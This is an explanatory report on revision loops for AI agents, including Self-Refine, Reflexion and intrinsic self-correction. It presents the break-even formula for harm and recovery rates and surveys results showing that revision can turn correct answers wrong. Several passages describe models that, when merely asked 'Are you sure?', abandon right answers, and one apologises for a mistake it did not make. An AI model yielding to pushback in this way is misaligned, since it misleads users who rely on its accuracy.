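# Revision loops that make correct agent outputs worse

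## What a revision loop is and why it was expected to help

A revision loop is a cycle in which an AI agent drafts an output, receives a review of it, and may replace it with a new version. Developers build these loops into question-answering systems, coding assistants and other agents because first drafts often contain mistakes, and a review gives the agent a chance to fix them. However, if the draft was already correct, the agent can introduce a mistake when it revises.

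The agents in this report run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage. A language model only produces text, so developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that runs the commands it writes. The software returns the result of each command as more text, and the model uses that result to write the next command, until the task is done or the agent runs out of steps. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), for example, ran an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent wrote commands such as "open drawer 6", read what the drawer contained, and went on to the next place to look. A coding agent works the same way on a folder of source files, with commands that open files, edit them and run programs.

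The simplest revision loop uses one model and three prompts. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an algorithm. The model M first drafts a response to the task x, giving y₀ = M(x). The same model then receives the task and the draft with a request for feedback, f₀ = M(x, y₀). Finally, it receives the task, the draft and the feedback with a request for an improved version, y₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀). The loop repeats on y₁, and the prompt keeps all earlier drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. It stops after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the paper's experiments) or when the feedback indicates that nothing more needs fixing.

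In its basic form, the algorithm returns the last version without comparing it with the draft it replaced. Madaan and colleagues added scores for choosing among versions on tasks such as inventing acronyms, where a revision could improve one quality but worsen another.

### Where the review comes from

In Self-Refine, the model that writes the draft also reviews it. Feedback also commonly comes from another model, from a user, or from tests or the agent's environment. These sources differ mainly in what new information they provide.

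*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for when a model reviews its own answer with no outside input. The second pass has the same question and the same learned knowledge as the first, so any gain has to come from more computation or from approaching the problem differently.

A second model may know things that the first doesn't, or may just make different mistakes. Sometimes the second model is a copy of the first, as in multi-agent debate, where several copies criticise each other's answers over a few rounds. A user may supply a fact that the agent could not have known, or may only object ("Are you sure?"), which gives no evidence about whether the answer is correct. Tests and environments provide feedback about events, such as a program crashing, a compiler printing an error, or a drawer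 turning out to be empty.

Outside feedback, such as another model's critique or a test result, can still be wrong. The coding agent in *Reflexion* wrote up to six tests per problem and ran its code against them. Running the code produced new information, but the expected results in those tests were the model's guesses.

### Four outcomes, shown on one patch

Judging whether a revision helped requires applying the same yes-or-no criterion before and after it, such as an answer key or a fixed set of tests. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, requires this for any such measurement. Four outcomes are then possible, and a small software example shows all of them.

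*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 2,294 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The model must resolve each issue with a patch, a file that lists the lines of code to change. At least one test that failed before the patch must pass after it, and further tests (a median of 51 per issue) check that existing behaviour still works. The model has no access to these tests.

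One of the tasks appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The login function in Django, a framework for building websites, queried the database even when it had no username to look up. The function first checks whether the caller supplied a username. If not, it looks for one under whatever name the site uses instead, such as an email address. The accepted fix adds two lines after that step to stop the function if there is still no username, or if there is no password.

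Suppose an agent has written this patch, and an automatic step asks it to re-check the work. The agent may leave the patch alone or tidy a comment, and the patch stays correct. Or it may decide, plausibly but wrongly, that the check for missing input belongs at the top of the function, and move those two lines up. The function then stops before it looks for the email address, so a login request that passes an email address instead of a username fails, although it worked in the original code. This revision is a harmful flip because it made a correct patch incorrect.

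The remaining two outcomes start from a wrong draft. If the first draft had put the two lines at the top, the review might have led the agent to move them down, which would have corrected the patch. This is a recovery. Or the agent might have reworded a comment and left the lines where they were, so the patch would have stayed wrong. Accuracy over many tasks rises only if recoveries outnumber harmful flips. If a patch already works, the re-check can only leave it working or break it, and the agent usually does not know whether its draft works.

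Working drafts have become far more common since these loops first appeared. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested resolved under 2% of the full SWE-bench benchmark. By September 2026, the top entry on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard* (2026) resolved 97% of a subset of 500 tasks screened by software engineers. That figure probably overstates skill on unfamiliar code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this subset after finding that models had seen some of the solutions in training and that flawed tests rejected some working patches. Even if the true rate is much lower, coding agents now produce many more correct drafts that a needless revision could break.

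### Early hopes and early results

People usually improve their work when they revise it. Madaan and colleagues gave the example of someone who drafts "Send me the data ASAP", notices that it may sound rude, and writes a more polite request. They expected a language model to benefit from revising in the same way.

A second reason came from work on mathematics. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic each. Cobbe and colleagues observed that a model writing out a solution had no mechanism for correcting its own errors, so one mistake could make the rest of the solution wrong. They used a second model, a verifier, to score 100 candidate solutions per problem and pick the best. This raised performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger.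 They described verification as generally simpler than generation.

This supports revision loops less than it might seem to, because the verifier was trained on solutions labeled by whether the final answer was right, and it chose among finished solutions instead of rewriting one. Even then, performance fell when it chose among more than about 400 candidates, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to wrong solutions that it scored highly.

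In 2023 the first results for actual loops looked very good. Madaan and colleagues tried Self-Refine on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. The share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, and a preference score for its dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4 rising only from 92.9% to 93.1%. They traced this to the feedback step, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source could identify wrong answers, the gain exceeded five points. The large improvements came mostly on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as writing a livelier reply or a faster program, so they are little evidence of what happens to an answer that is simply correct.

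*Reflexion* extended the idea to agents that retry tasks they have failed. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with that note in memory. The agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks. It also solved 91.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone.

In two less prominent results from the same paper, revision lowered accuracy. On MBPP, another set of Python exercises, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues blamed the tests that the agent had written for itself. Of the MBPP programs that passed these tests, 16% were wrong, against about 1% on HumanEval. Of the MBPP programs that failed them, 59% were right. Shinn and colleagues considered these false alarms less harmful than missed errors, because the agent might recognise a bad test and keep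 its code. The second result came from 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60% and the full method solved 68%, but the agent solved only 52% when it reflected without any tests to run. It could not tell when its code was right, so it kept editing in every round, making what Shinn and colleagues called "harmful edits".

Later that year Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct one in the first place. They found that some of the published gains depended on an answer key. In those experiments the loop stopped once an answer matched the key, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-4 improved from 191 to 195 right answers on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems. Without it, GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction and to 178 after two.

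A net loss of eight problems out of 200 would be weak evidence on its own. As Reitich points out, that figure is the number of correct answers that became wrong minus the number of wrong answers that became right. But other models also got worse, though the size of the drop varied widely. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% on GSM8K after one round, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. On all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, GPT-3.5 lost less than a percentage point.

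In one of the spoiled answers, GPT-3.5 was asked how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly answered $75. When prompted to find problems with this answer, it kept the correct daily cost of $2.50 but multiplied it by 15, the number of four-packs he needs, instead of by 30 days, and apologised for its earlier mistake. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. They argued that a request for review adds nothing that helps to answer the question and can lead the model away from what was already its best response.

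Huang and colleagues also found that a weak first prompt could make revision look useful. One Self-Refine task asked for text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly say that all of them had to appear. Self-Refine had raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, the first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

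*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the conflicting studies and concluded that correction works where reliable outside feedback exists, such as the result of running code. Models could improve an answer when they had a sound critique of it, but they struggled to produce one for their own work. The survey found no convincing case of success with a model's own prompted feedback on general tasks, except those with unusually easy checks, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can verify each name separately. It also found that large-scale training for the purpose could make correction work, so the failures of 2023 do not settle how later models behave. Developers had begun to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach models to recognise their own mistakes, as OpenAI did with its model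 o1.

Studies from 2026 found that revision can improve outputs or make them worse, so the open question is when it does harm. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports large improvements and clear declines across 29 open-weight models. Reitich (2026) found that the same kind of revision step helped in one pairing of models and hurt when the two models swapped roles.

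## When revision loses more than it gains

Three numbers determine whether revising every output raises or lowers accuracy. Initial accuracy, a, is the share of outputs that are correct before revision. The harm rate, h, is the share of initially correct outputs that are wrong after revision. The recovery rate, r, is the share of initially wrong outputs that are correct after revision. Because h and r are percentages of different groups, comparing them directly can mislead.

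A revision step with r = 0.35 and h = 0.05 fixes 35% of wrong drafts and breaks 5% of right ones. Over 2,000 tasks, an agent that starts at 70% accuracy has 600 wrong drafts and 1,400 right ones. Revision fixes 210 and breaks 70, so the agent gets 140 more tasks right and accuracy rises by 7 percentage points. An agent that starts at 95% has 100 wrong drafts and 1,900 right ones. The same step fixes 35 and breaks 95, so accuracy falls by 3 points.

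In general, wrong drafts make up 1 − a of the tasks and a share r of them recover, while right drafts make up a and a share h of them flip. Therefore:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah

This formula is arithmetic and assumes nothing about how models behave, so it holds exactly for any set of tasks on which someone has measured all three numbers. Several groups have published it, with different names for its terms. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes accuracy after revision as a weighted sum of a "confidence level" (1 − h) and a "critique score" (r). *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) calls h the error introduction rate and r the error correction rate. Reitich calls them "corruption" and "correction". *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for agents that a second model interrupts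 partway through a task.

### The break-even accuracy

Gains and losses cancel when (1 − a)r = ah, which gives a = r/(r + h). In the example, this break-even accuracy is 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%. Revising every output helps an agent that starts below break-even and hurts one that starts above it. Revision can still help the more accurate agent if a gate limits it to tasks on which the agent's accuracy is below break-even.

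The same condition can be written as r/h > a/(1 − a), which Liu and Meng use as their rule for when to keep iterating. The right-hand side is the number of correct drafts for every wrong one. In the example, r is seven times h, which is well above the threshold of about 2.3 when 70% of drafts are correct but far below the threshold of 19 when 95% are.

The same reviewer is therefore more likely to lower a better model's accuracy, because more of that model's drafts are already correct. At 95% initial accuracy, revision helps only if the recovery rate r is more than 19 times the harm rate h. Reitich points out that because r cannot exceed 1, no recovery rate can offset a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%. The example's harm rate of 5% is just under that limit, so the reviewer would have to fix 95% of the wrong drafts to break even. At 99% initial accuracy, the limit on h drops to about 1%.

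One of Zhang's results is very close to the worked example. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B first answered 2,921 of 3,270 questions correctly, or 89.3%. Revision fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke 5.4% of its right ones. At those rates, revision breaks even when initial accuracy is 86.5%. The model started slightly above that, and revision lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points.

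The break-even formula gives harmful flips and recoveries equal weight, which may not suit every use. Zhang weights harmful flips by λ, the harm of one flip relative to the benefit of one recovery. When an agent revises every output, the break-even accuracy becomes r/(r + λh). With λ = 3, break-even in the example falls from 87.5% to 70%, and even the weaker agent gains nothing from revision. Zhang's formula also subtracts a penalty for the extra computation.

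### Better models also review differently

When a model reviews its own work, switching to a better model also changes h and r. Yang and colleagues measured both rates for 11 models by asking each question a second time. On the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo changed 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 8.3% for Llama-3-8B. Yet GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, while Llama-3-8B's rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. Llama-3-8B also corrected more of its wrong answers (44.9% against 23.9%), but the starting accuracies explain why one model got worse and the other improved. If the two models had kept their rates and swapped starting accuracies, GPT-4 Turbo would have gained about 5 points and Llama-3-8B would have lost about 5.

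A strong model can avoid the loss by hardly ever changing a right answer. Qwen2.5-72B started at 95.7% in the same experiment and broke only 0.1% of its right answers. It fixed just 7.5% of its wrong ones but still gained 0.2 points. Liu and Meng found a similar pattern across seven models and three datasets. Only models with a harm rate below 0.5% avoided a loss, such as o3-mini, which gained 3.4 points, and Claude Opus 4.6, which gained 0.6. GPT-5 lost accuracy. The 0.5% threshold is probably specific to those models and tasks, since the formula also depends on r. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, Llama-3-70B broke 2.7% of its right answers and still gained two points because it fixed 48.1% of its wrong ones.

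Recovery may also get harder as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, in problem setup or reasoning, and that these are harder to fix than arithmetic slips. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The evidence that this pattern holds more widely is still thin, but if it does, r falls as a rises, and the break-even accuracy falls when it would have to rise for revision to remain useful.

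Changing the prompt does not easily help a model correct more wrong answers while spoiling fewer correct ones. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts with Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. When they asked the question again, the model changed 8.3% of its correct answers to wrong ones (h) and corrected 44.9% of its wrong ones (r). A prompt that encouraged the model to trust its answer lowered h to 6.5% but also lowered r to 32.9%. A prompt that told it to look for errors raised r only to 47.9%, but raised h to 22.3%. At the model's initial accuracy of 71%, these rates imply gains of about 7 and 5 percentage points for the first two prompts and a loss of about 2 points for the third.

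### Testing the condition on agents

Vasudev and colleagues tested the break-even condition on agents that use tools. At each step, a small critic model estimated the chance that the run would fail. When the estimate exceeded 60%, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. The critic separated failing cases from successful ones well, with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning a 94% probability that it scores a random failing case above a random successful one.

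The interventions still made some agents much less successful. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the intervention. On ALFWorld, the simulated household chores, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on only 5.8% of tasks, and the best intervention raised this to 8.6%. But a low success rate did not guarantee a gain. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 18.9% of the time and every intervention made it worse, although the test had only 30 tasks.

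A small trial run can estimate the rates in advance. In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Vasudev and colleagues measured r at about 12% and h at about 56%, which puts break-even at roughly 18% success. Qwen-3-8B's success rate in the pilot was 10.7%, so they predicted a gain, and the full test of 202 tasks showed one. The estimate of h is rough because few pilot tasks succeeded without the critic. It may also include some ordinary variation between runs, since the runs with and without the critic were separate.

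A strong agent, by contrast, produces few wrong drafts, so a small pilot gives only a rough estimate of r. At 95% accuracy, 200 tasks yield only ten wrong drafts.

### What before-and-after totals hide

Many studies report only accuracy before and after revision. Readers cannot recover h and r from those totals, because many combinations of flips produce the same net change.

Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 had a net loss of eight correct answers out of 200 after one round of revision. Reitich shows that this result is consistent with a wide range of recovery rates. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so revision corrected between 0 and 9 answers and made between 8 and 17 correct ones wrong. It therefore harmed between 4% and 9% of the correct answers, and could have fixed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the wrong ones.

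A reviewer that breaks eight correct answers and fixes none is useless to any model. One that breaks 17 but fixes all nine wrong answers would have a break-even accuracy of about 92%, so it could greatly help a weaker model.

When Huang and colleagues used an answer key, revision could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so GPT-4's gain of four correct answers means it must have corrected exactly four wrong ones.

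A near-zero change in accuracy can mean that revision left the answers alone or that it broke about as many as it fixed. Zhang found that Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216 on GSM8K after revision corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 right ones wrong. OLMo-3-7B stayed at 533 because its revision step kept every answer.

### Repeated rounds

Many loops revise more than once. If h and r stay the same in every round, the process is a two-state Markov chain: each answer is either right or wrong, and its chance of switching depends only on its current state. A right answer stays right with probability 1 − h, and a wrong one becomes right with probability r. If aₜ is accuracy after t rounds, then:

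aₜ₊₁ = aₜ(1 − h) + (1 − aₜ)r

Accuracy stops changing when it reaches the break-even accuracy, r/(r + h). Subtracting that value from both sides shows that each round multiplies the distance to it by 1 − r − h. In the example this factor is 0.6, so each round removes 40% of the remaining distance.

| | Starting at 70% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| After round 1 | 77.0% | 92.0% |
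| After round 2 | 81.2% | 90.2% |
| After round 3 | 83.7% | 89.1% |
| Limit | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Both agents end up at the same accuracy, so the stronger one gradually loses the whole advantage of its better first drafts. Answers also keep changing after accuracy has levelled off. At 87.5% accuracy on 2,000 tasks, each round breaks about 88 right answers and fixes about 88 wrong ones, so which tasks the agent gets right depends on when the loop stops.

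Low harm rates can add up in this way. Liu and Meng, who use the same two-state model, report that GPT-4o-mini lost 6.2 points with a harm rate of 2%. One round at that rate can remove at most 2 points, so the loss presumably built up over several rounds. When they prompted GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first, the harm rate dropped to zero and it gained 0.2 points instead.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the formula for accuracy after any number of rounds. To test it, they estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds, with eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. They also set Llama-3-8B's initial accuracy artificially to values from 0% to 100%, and accuracy converged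 to the same level each time. They call this level an upper bound, but it is one only for a model that starts below it. Llama-3-8B started above it on GSM8K with the prompt "Are you sure?", and its accuracy fell with each round.

### How far the constant-rate assumption holds

The assumption of constant rates was more likely to hold in the experiments by Yang and colleagues because the model was given only its latest answer in each round. It had no record of how many times it had already changed its answer. Many agents keep that record, as Self-Refine does.

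Reitich tested whether an answer's current correctness is enough to predict what a later step will do to it. Mistral answered a set of generated maths problems, then answered them again after seeing a worked solution from Llama 3.2. A third model, Qwen 2.5, then checked the answers and replaced those it judged wrong. Reitich measured the rates for each step, multiplied them, and compared the result with the actual end-to-end results. The average discrepancy within each batch of 600 problems was between 0.02 and 0.06, although for one type of problem a probability was off by 13 percentage points.

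The chained rates were less accurate on new problems. Reitich used rates from two batches to predict final accuracy on a third, and the predictions were 12 points too high for pairs of linear equations and 11 points too high for the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced these errors to about 2 and 6 points. The steps in this chain were different operations, so the test does not show whether one operation keeps the same rates when an agent repeats it.

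A related test used a single revision step and varied the mix of tasks. With an equal mix of five levels of arithmetic nesting, one overall pair of rates predicted Mistral's accuracy on new problems to within 0.8 points on average. When Reitich reweighted the problems so that only one level counted, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. GSM8K problems have no such labels, and features like question length did little to separate tasks with different rates. Measured rates are therefore a reasonable guide to more tasks of the same kind, but their predictions can be very inaccurate if the mix changes.

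Differences between tasks will probably also make the rates drift over repeated rounds. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which studies program repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. In an extreme case, a reviewer might always fix the easiest 35% of wrong drafts and never fix the rest. Its recovery rate on that initial set of wrong drafts would be 35% in the first round and zero in the second.

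DeepSeek's results in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* look somewhat like this. The model fixed 20% of its errors in the first round and made almost no further progress. If it had kept fixing 20% of the remaining errors each round without undoing any fixes, it would have fixed about half of them after three rounds. GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third round, by which point they had fixed 68% and 61% of their errors.

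The harm rate can also change between rounds. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models get worse at recognising the correct answers still in the loop as the rounds go on. This makes sense if a loop releases answers once the model accepts them, because the remaining correct answers are ones the model has already doubted. A harm rate measured in the first round would then be too low for those answers.

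Some of Huang and colleagues' results do not easily fit constant rates. GPT-4-Turbo went from 91.5% to 88.0% on GSM8K, then back up to 90.0%. With constant rates, accuracy can reverse direction only if r + h is greater than 1, which would mean that a wrong draft is more likely than a right one to be right after review. The rebound was only four problems out of 200, so it could be chance. GPT-3.5's rebound on common-sense questions is harder to attribute to chance. Its accuracy fell sharply to 38.1% in the first round, then rose to 41.8% in the second, a gain of about 45 questions out of 1,221. Either the rates changed between rounds, or the prompt pushed the model so strongly to switch answers that wrong drafts were more likely than right ones to end up right.

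## How often models overturn their own right answers

Zhang measured intrinsic self-correction in 82 combinations of model and task, using 29 open-weight models. The questions came from BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if a list of correlations between variables supports a causal claim.

Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Most of the losses on BoolQ and GSM8K were smaller than one percentage point, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.8% to 72.3% on BoolQ. Some gains were much larger, such as Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause.

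For a few combinations, Zhang also counted the individual flips:

| Model and task | Right at first | Broken (h) | Wrong at first | Fixed (r) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 230 | 44 (19.1%) | 1,089 | 381 (35.0%) | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,921 | 159 (5.4%) | 349 | 122 (35.0%) | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 1,049 | 44 (4.2%) | 270 | 130 (48.1%) | +6.5 |
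| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 1,441 | 49 (3.4%) | 805 | 213 (26.5%) | +7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 1,496 | 50 (3.3%) | 750 | 301 (40.1%) | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 1,220 | 31 (2.5%) | 99 | 27 (27.3%) | −0.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 2,807 | 40 (1.4%) | 463 | 96 (20.7%) | +1.7 |

The two Llama models had the same recovery rate, but Llama-3.1-8B changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often as Llama-3.1-70B. The 8B model still gained 25.5 points while the 70B model lost accuracy, because the 8B model had only 230 right answers before revision.

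Zhang chose most of these rows as examples, so they do not show a typical harm rate. Some of the other combinations must have had fairly high rates, because a fall in accuracy sets a minimum for the harm rate. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ fell 8.5 points from 80.8%, so it lost at least 10.5% of its right answers. The wording of the review prompt also changed how often the same model flipped its answers.

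### Tasks where a second look helps

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They expected revision to work best where a model can check its answer against explicit rules. Their clearest case was SAT, a type of logic problem in which the model receives a list of clauses such as "x1 or not x2" and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

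All five models tested improved on SAT. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%. Harmful flips affected at most 2.1% of the SAT problems, but up to 13.25% of the questions on two harder benchmarks: BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions.

Those percentages are shares of all questions, so they are lower than the harm rates. Dividing by initial accuracy gives a harm rate of at most about 6% on SAT. The 13.25% figure comes from Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, where only 35% of its first answers were right, so its harm rate was 38%.

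The harm rate was higher still on HLE, at 77%. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 22 of 200 questions right at first, then changed 17 of those answers to wrong ones. It also fixed 22 wrong answers, so its accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%. Many of the original right answers were probably lucky guesses, because after review the model was right on 23% of the questions it had first got right, only modestly more than the 12% for those it had first got wrong.

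Of the study's two strongest models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview overturned none of its right answers on SAT, about 0.5% on the short-answer part of BBEH and 3.5% on the multiple-choice part. The other, Gemini 2.5 Pro, overturned 27% on HLE. The difficulty of the questions probably accounts for much of that gap, though the models also differ.

Stav and colleagues also had two other language models rate how easy each of the 23 tasks in BBEH was to check. Tasks rated easier to check tended to gain more from revision (a rank correlation of 0.65), while initial accuracy had almost no relationship with the gain (0.05). Revision raised average accuracy by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles, where a model can test its solution against the clues, and lowered it by 4.3 points on movie recommendations, where a model has no comparable test for whether someone will like a film.

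When a model cannot check an answer directly, it may solve the problem again instead. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* gave three models their own wrong answers to maths problems. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of its 148 wrong answers as wrong, yet in a separate test it corrected 43 of them. Most of those corrections therefore probably came from a new attempt rather than from finding the mistake. A new attempt can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, but this experiment could not measure how often that happens because it included only wrong answers.

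Average gains from revision can also reflect a weak first attempt. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared correction methods across several models. Self-Refine raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5% to 91.7%, but asking the models to reason step by step from the start gave 92.0%. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 75.1% to 81.8%, while step-by-step prompting lowered it to 72.6%. Reflexion without outside tools lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points on five of the six benchmarks where they tried it. They did not report harmful flips and recoveries separately.

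### A model trained to reflect

The models in these experiments had no special training to follow the review prompt they received. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained Qwen2.5-7B to review its work in every answer. The model drafts its reasoning, writes a short judgement of whether that reasoning is reliable, and then gives its final answer. Training rewarded the model when its judgement matched whether the draft was right, and when it answered "I don't know" to a question that none of its 16 attempts had got right.

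They then tested it on 3,220 questions from four benchmarks. Of 2,454 right drafts, 22 became wrong, a harm rate of 0.9%. Another 33 right drafts ended with no usable answer, and counting those as losses raises the figure to 2.2%. The model fixed 82 of its 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and gave no answer for another 210.

Recovery was also low, so the net gain was only 27 right answers, or 0.8 points. At these rates, revision would lower a model's score if its initial accuracy were above about 92%, counting only the 22 wrong answers as harm, or above about 83%, counting the 33 missing answers too.

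These counts cover only the trained model, so they do not show how much of the low harm rate came from the training. Training with three cycles of reflection and correction instead of one lowered the share of GSM8K questions answered correctly from 85.0% to 77.9%. The model declined to answer more often, but its accuracy on the questions it did answer also fell, from 90.6% to 88.1%.

Apart from Liu and Meng's results, few flip counts exist for the most capable reasoning models. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 right answers when asked "Are you sure?", and Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned none. That question is closer to pushback than to a neutral request to check. With only 20 answers, GPT-5.2's result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

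### Reflection before the answer is given

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they often reach a candidate answer well before the end of it. If they keep checking it, they are running a revision loop inside a single output.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied how often reasoning models overturn their own right answers, using eight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and five sets of maths problems. The researchers used another language model to extract every candidate answer from each chain of thought. People who checked 426 of these extractions agreed with 94% of them. The researchers then compared each candidate with the next to see whether the reflection in between had changed the answer.

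More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and those that corrected a wrong answer mostly made up less than 2%. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points from the first candidate answer to the final one, depending on the model. Corrections therefore outnumbered changes from right to wrong in all eight models, but neither was common. The text after the first candidate answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the models' output.

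This is a better result than many separate review steps produce, possibly because the model gets no signal in the middle of a chain of thought that its answer may be wrong. However, the models did not direct their checking very well. They reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on chains of thought with different amounts of reflection. Models trained on examples cut off at the sixth candidate answer scored about 4.1 points higher than those trained on examples cut off at the first. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first candidates and only 0.3 from later reflection. Training on more reflection seems to have helped the models get the answer right the first time.

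Even when results improve on average, some chains of thought can still reach the right answer and then change it to a wrong one. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that fail to recognise a correct answer and backtrack unnecessarily. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls this "harmful overthinking" and tracks it by checking whether the answer is right at successive points in the reasoning.

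Other evidence is less direct. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 attempts by the model Nemotron-4B at competition maths problems. Wrong attempts contained more unproductive self-reflection than right attempts of the same length. Reflection may have led the model away from the right answer, or harder problems may have caused both the extra reflection and the errors.

### How much of the change is real

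Most of these studies use a program to find the model's final answer in its text. If the program cannot find one, it usually marks the question wrong. A model may have worked out the right answer but reached its length limit before stating it, or stated it in a format the program does not recognise. If this happens at different rates before and after revision, measured accuracy changes even when the model's answers stay the same.

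Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, showed how to separate these effects:

change in accuracy = content + format recovery + format loss

The content part covers questions where both answers are readable. It equals recoveries minus harmful flips, divided by the total number of questions. Format recovery covers questions where the first answer was unreadable and the revised one is readable and right. Format loss, which is negative, covers questions where the first answer was right and the revised one is unreadable. If both answers are unreadable, the program marks both wrong, so the score doesn't change. The three parts therefore add up exactly to the measured change.

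Suppose a model answers 100 questions. At first, 70 answers are right, 20 are readable but wrong, and 10 are unreadable. Revision then changes the score on 12 questions:

| First answer | Revised answer | Questions | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Readable but wrong | 3 | −3 (content) |
| Readable but wrong | Right | 2 | +2 (content) |
| Unreadable | Right | 6 | +6 (format recovery) |
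| Right | Unreadable | 1 | −1 (format loss) |

The model changed three readable right answers to wrong ones and corrected only two readable wrong ones, so the content part is −1. Revision still appears to help because accuracy rises from 70% to 74%.

The same problem distorts the break-even calculation. The raw counts give a recovery rate of 8/30 (27%) and a harm rate of 4/70 (5.7%). These rates put break-even accuracy at about 82%, which suggests that a model starting at 70% should revise everything. Among the 89 questions with two readable answers, the recovery rate is 10% and the harm rate is 4.3%, which puts break-even accuracy at about 70%. The model starts at 78% on these questions, so revision lowers its accuracy on them.

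Format recovery can still be useful, especially if another program has to read the answer. But a clearer first prompt or a higher length limit might achieve the same thing without putting right answers at risk.

### The same models under two sets of prompts

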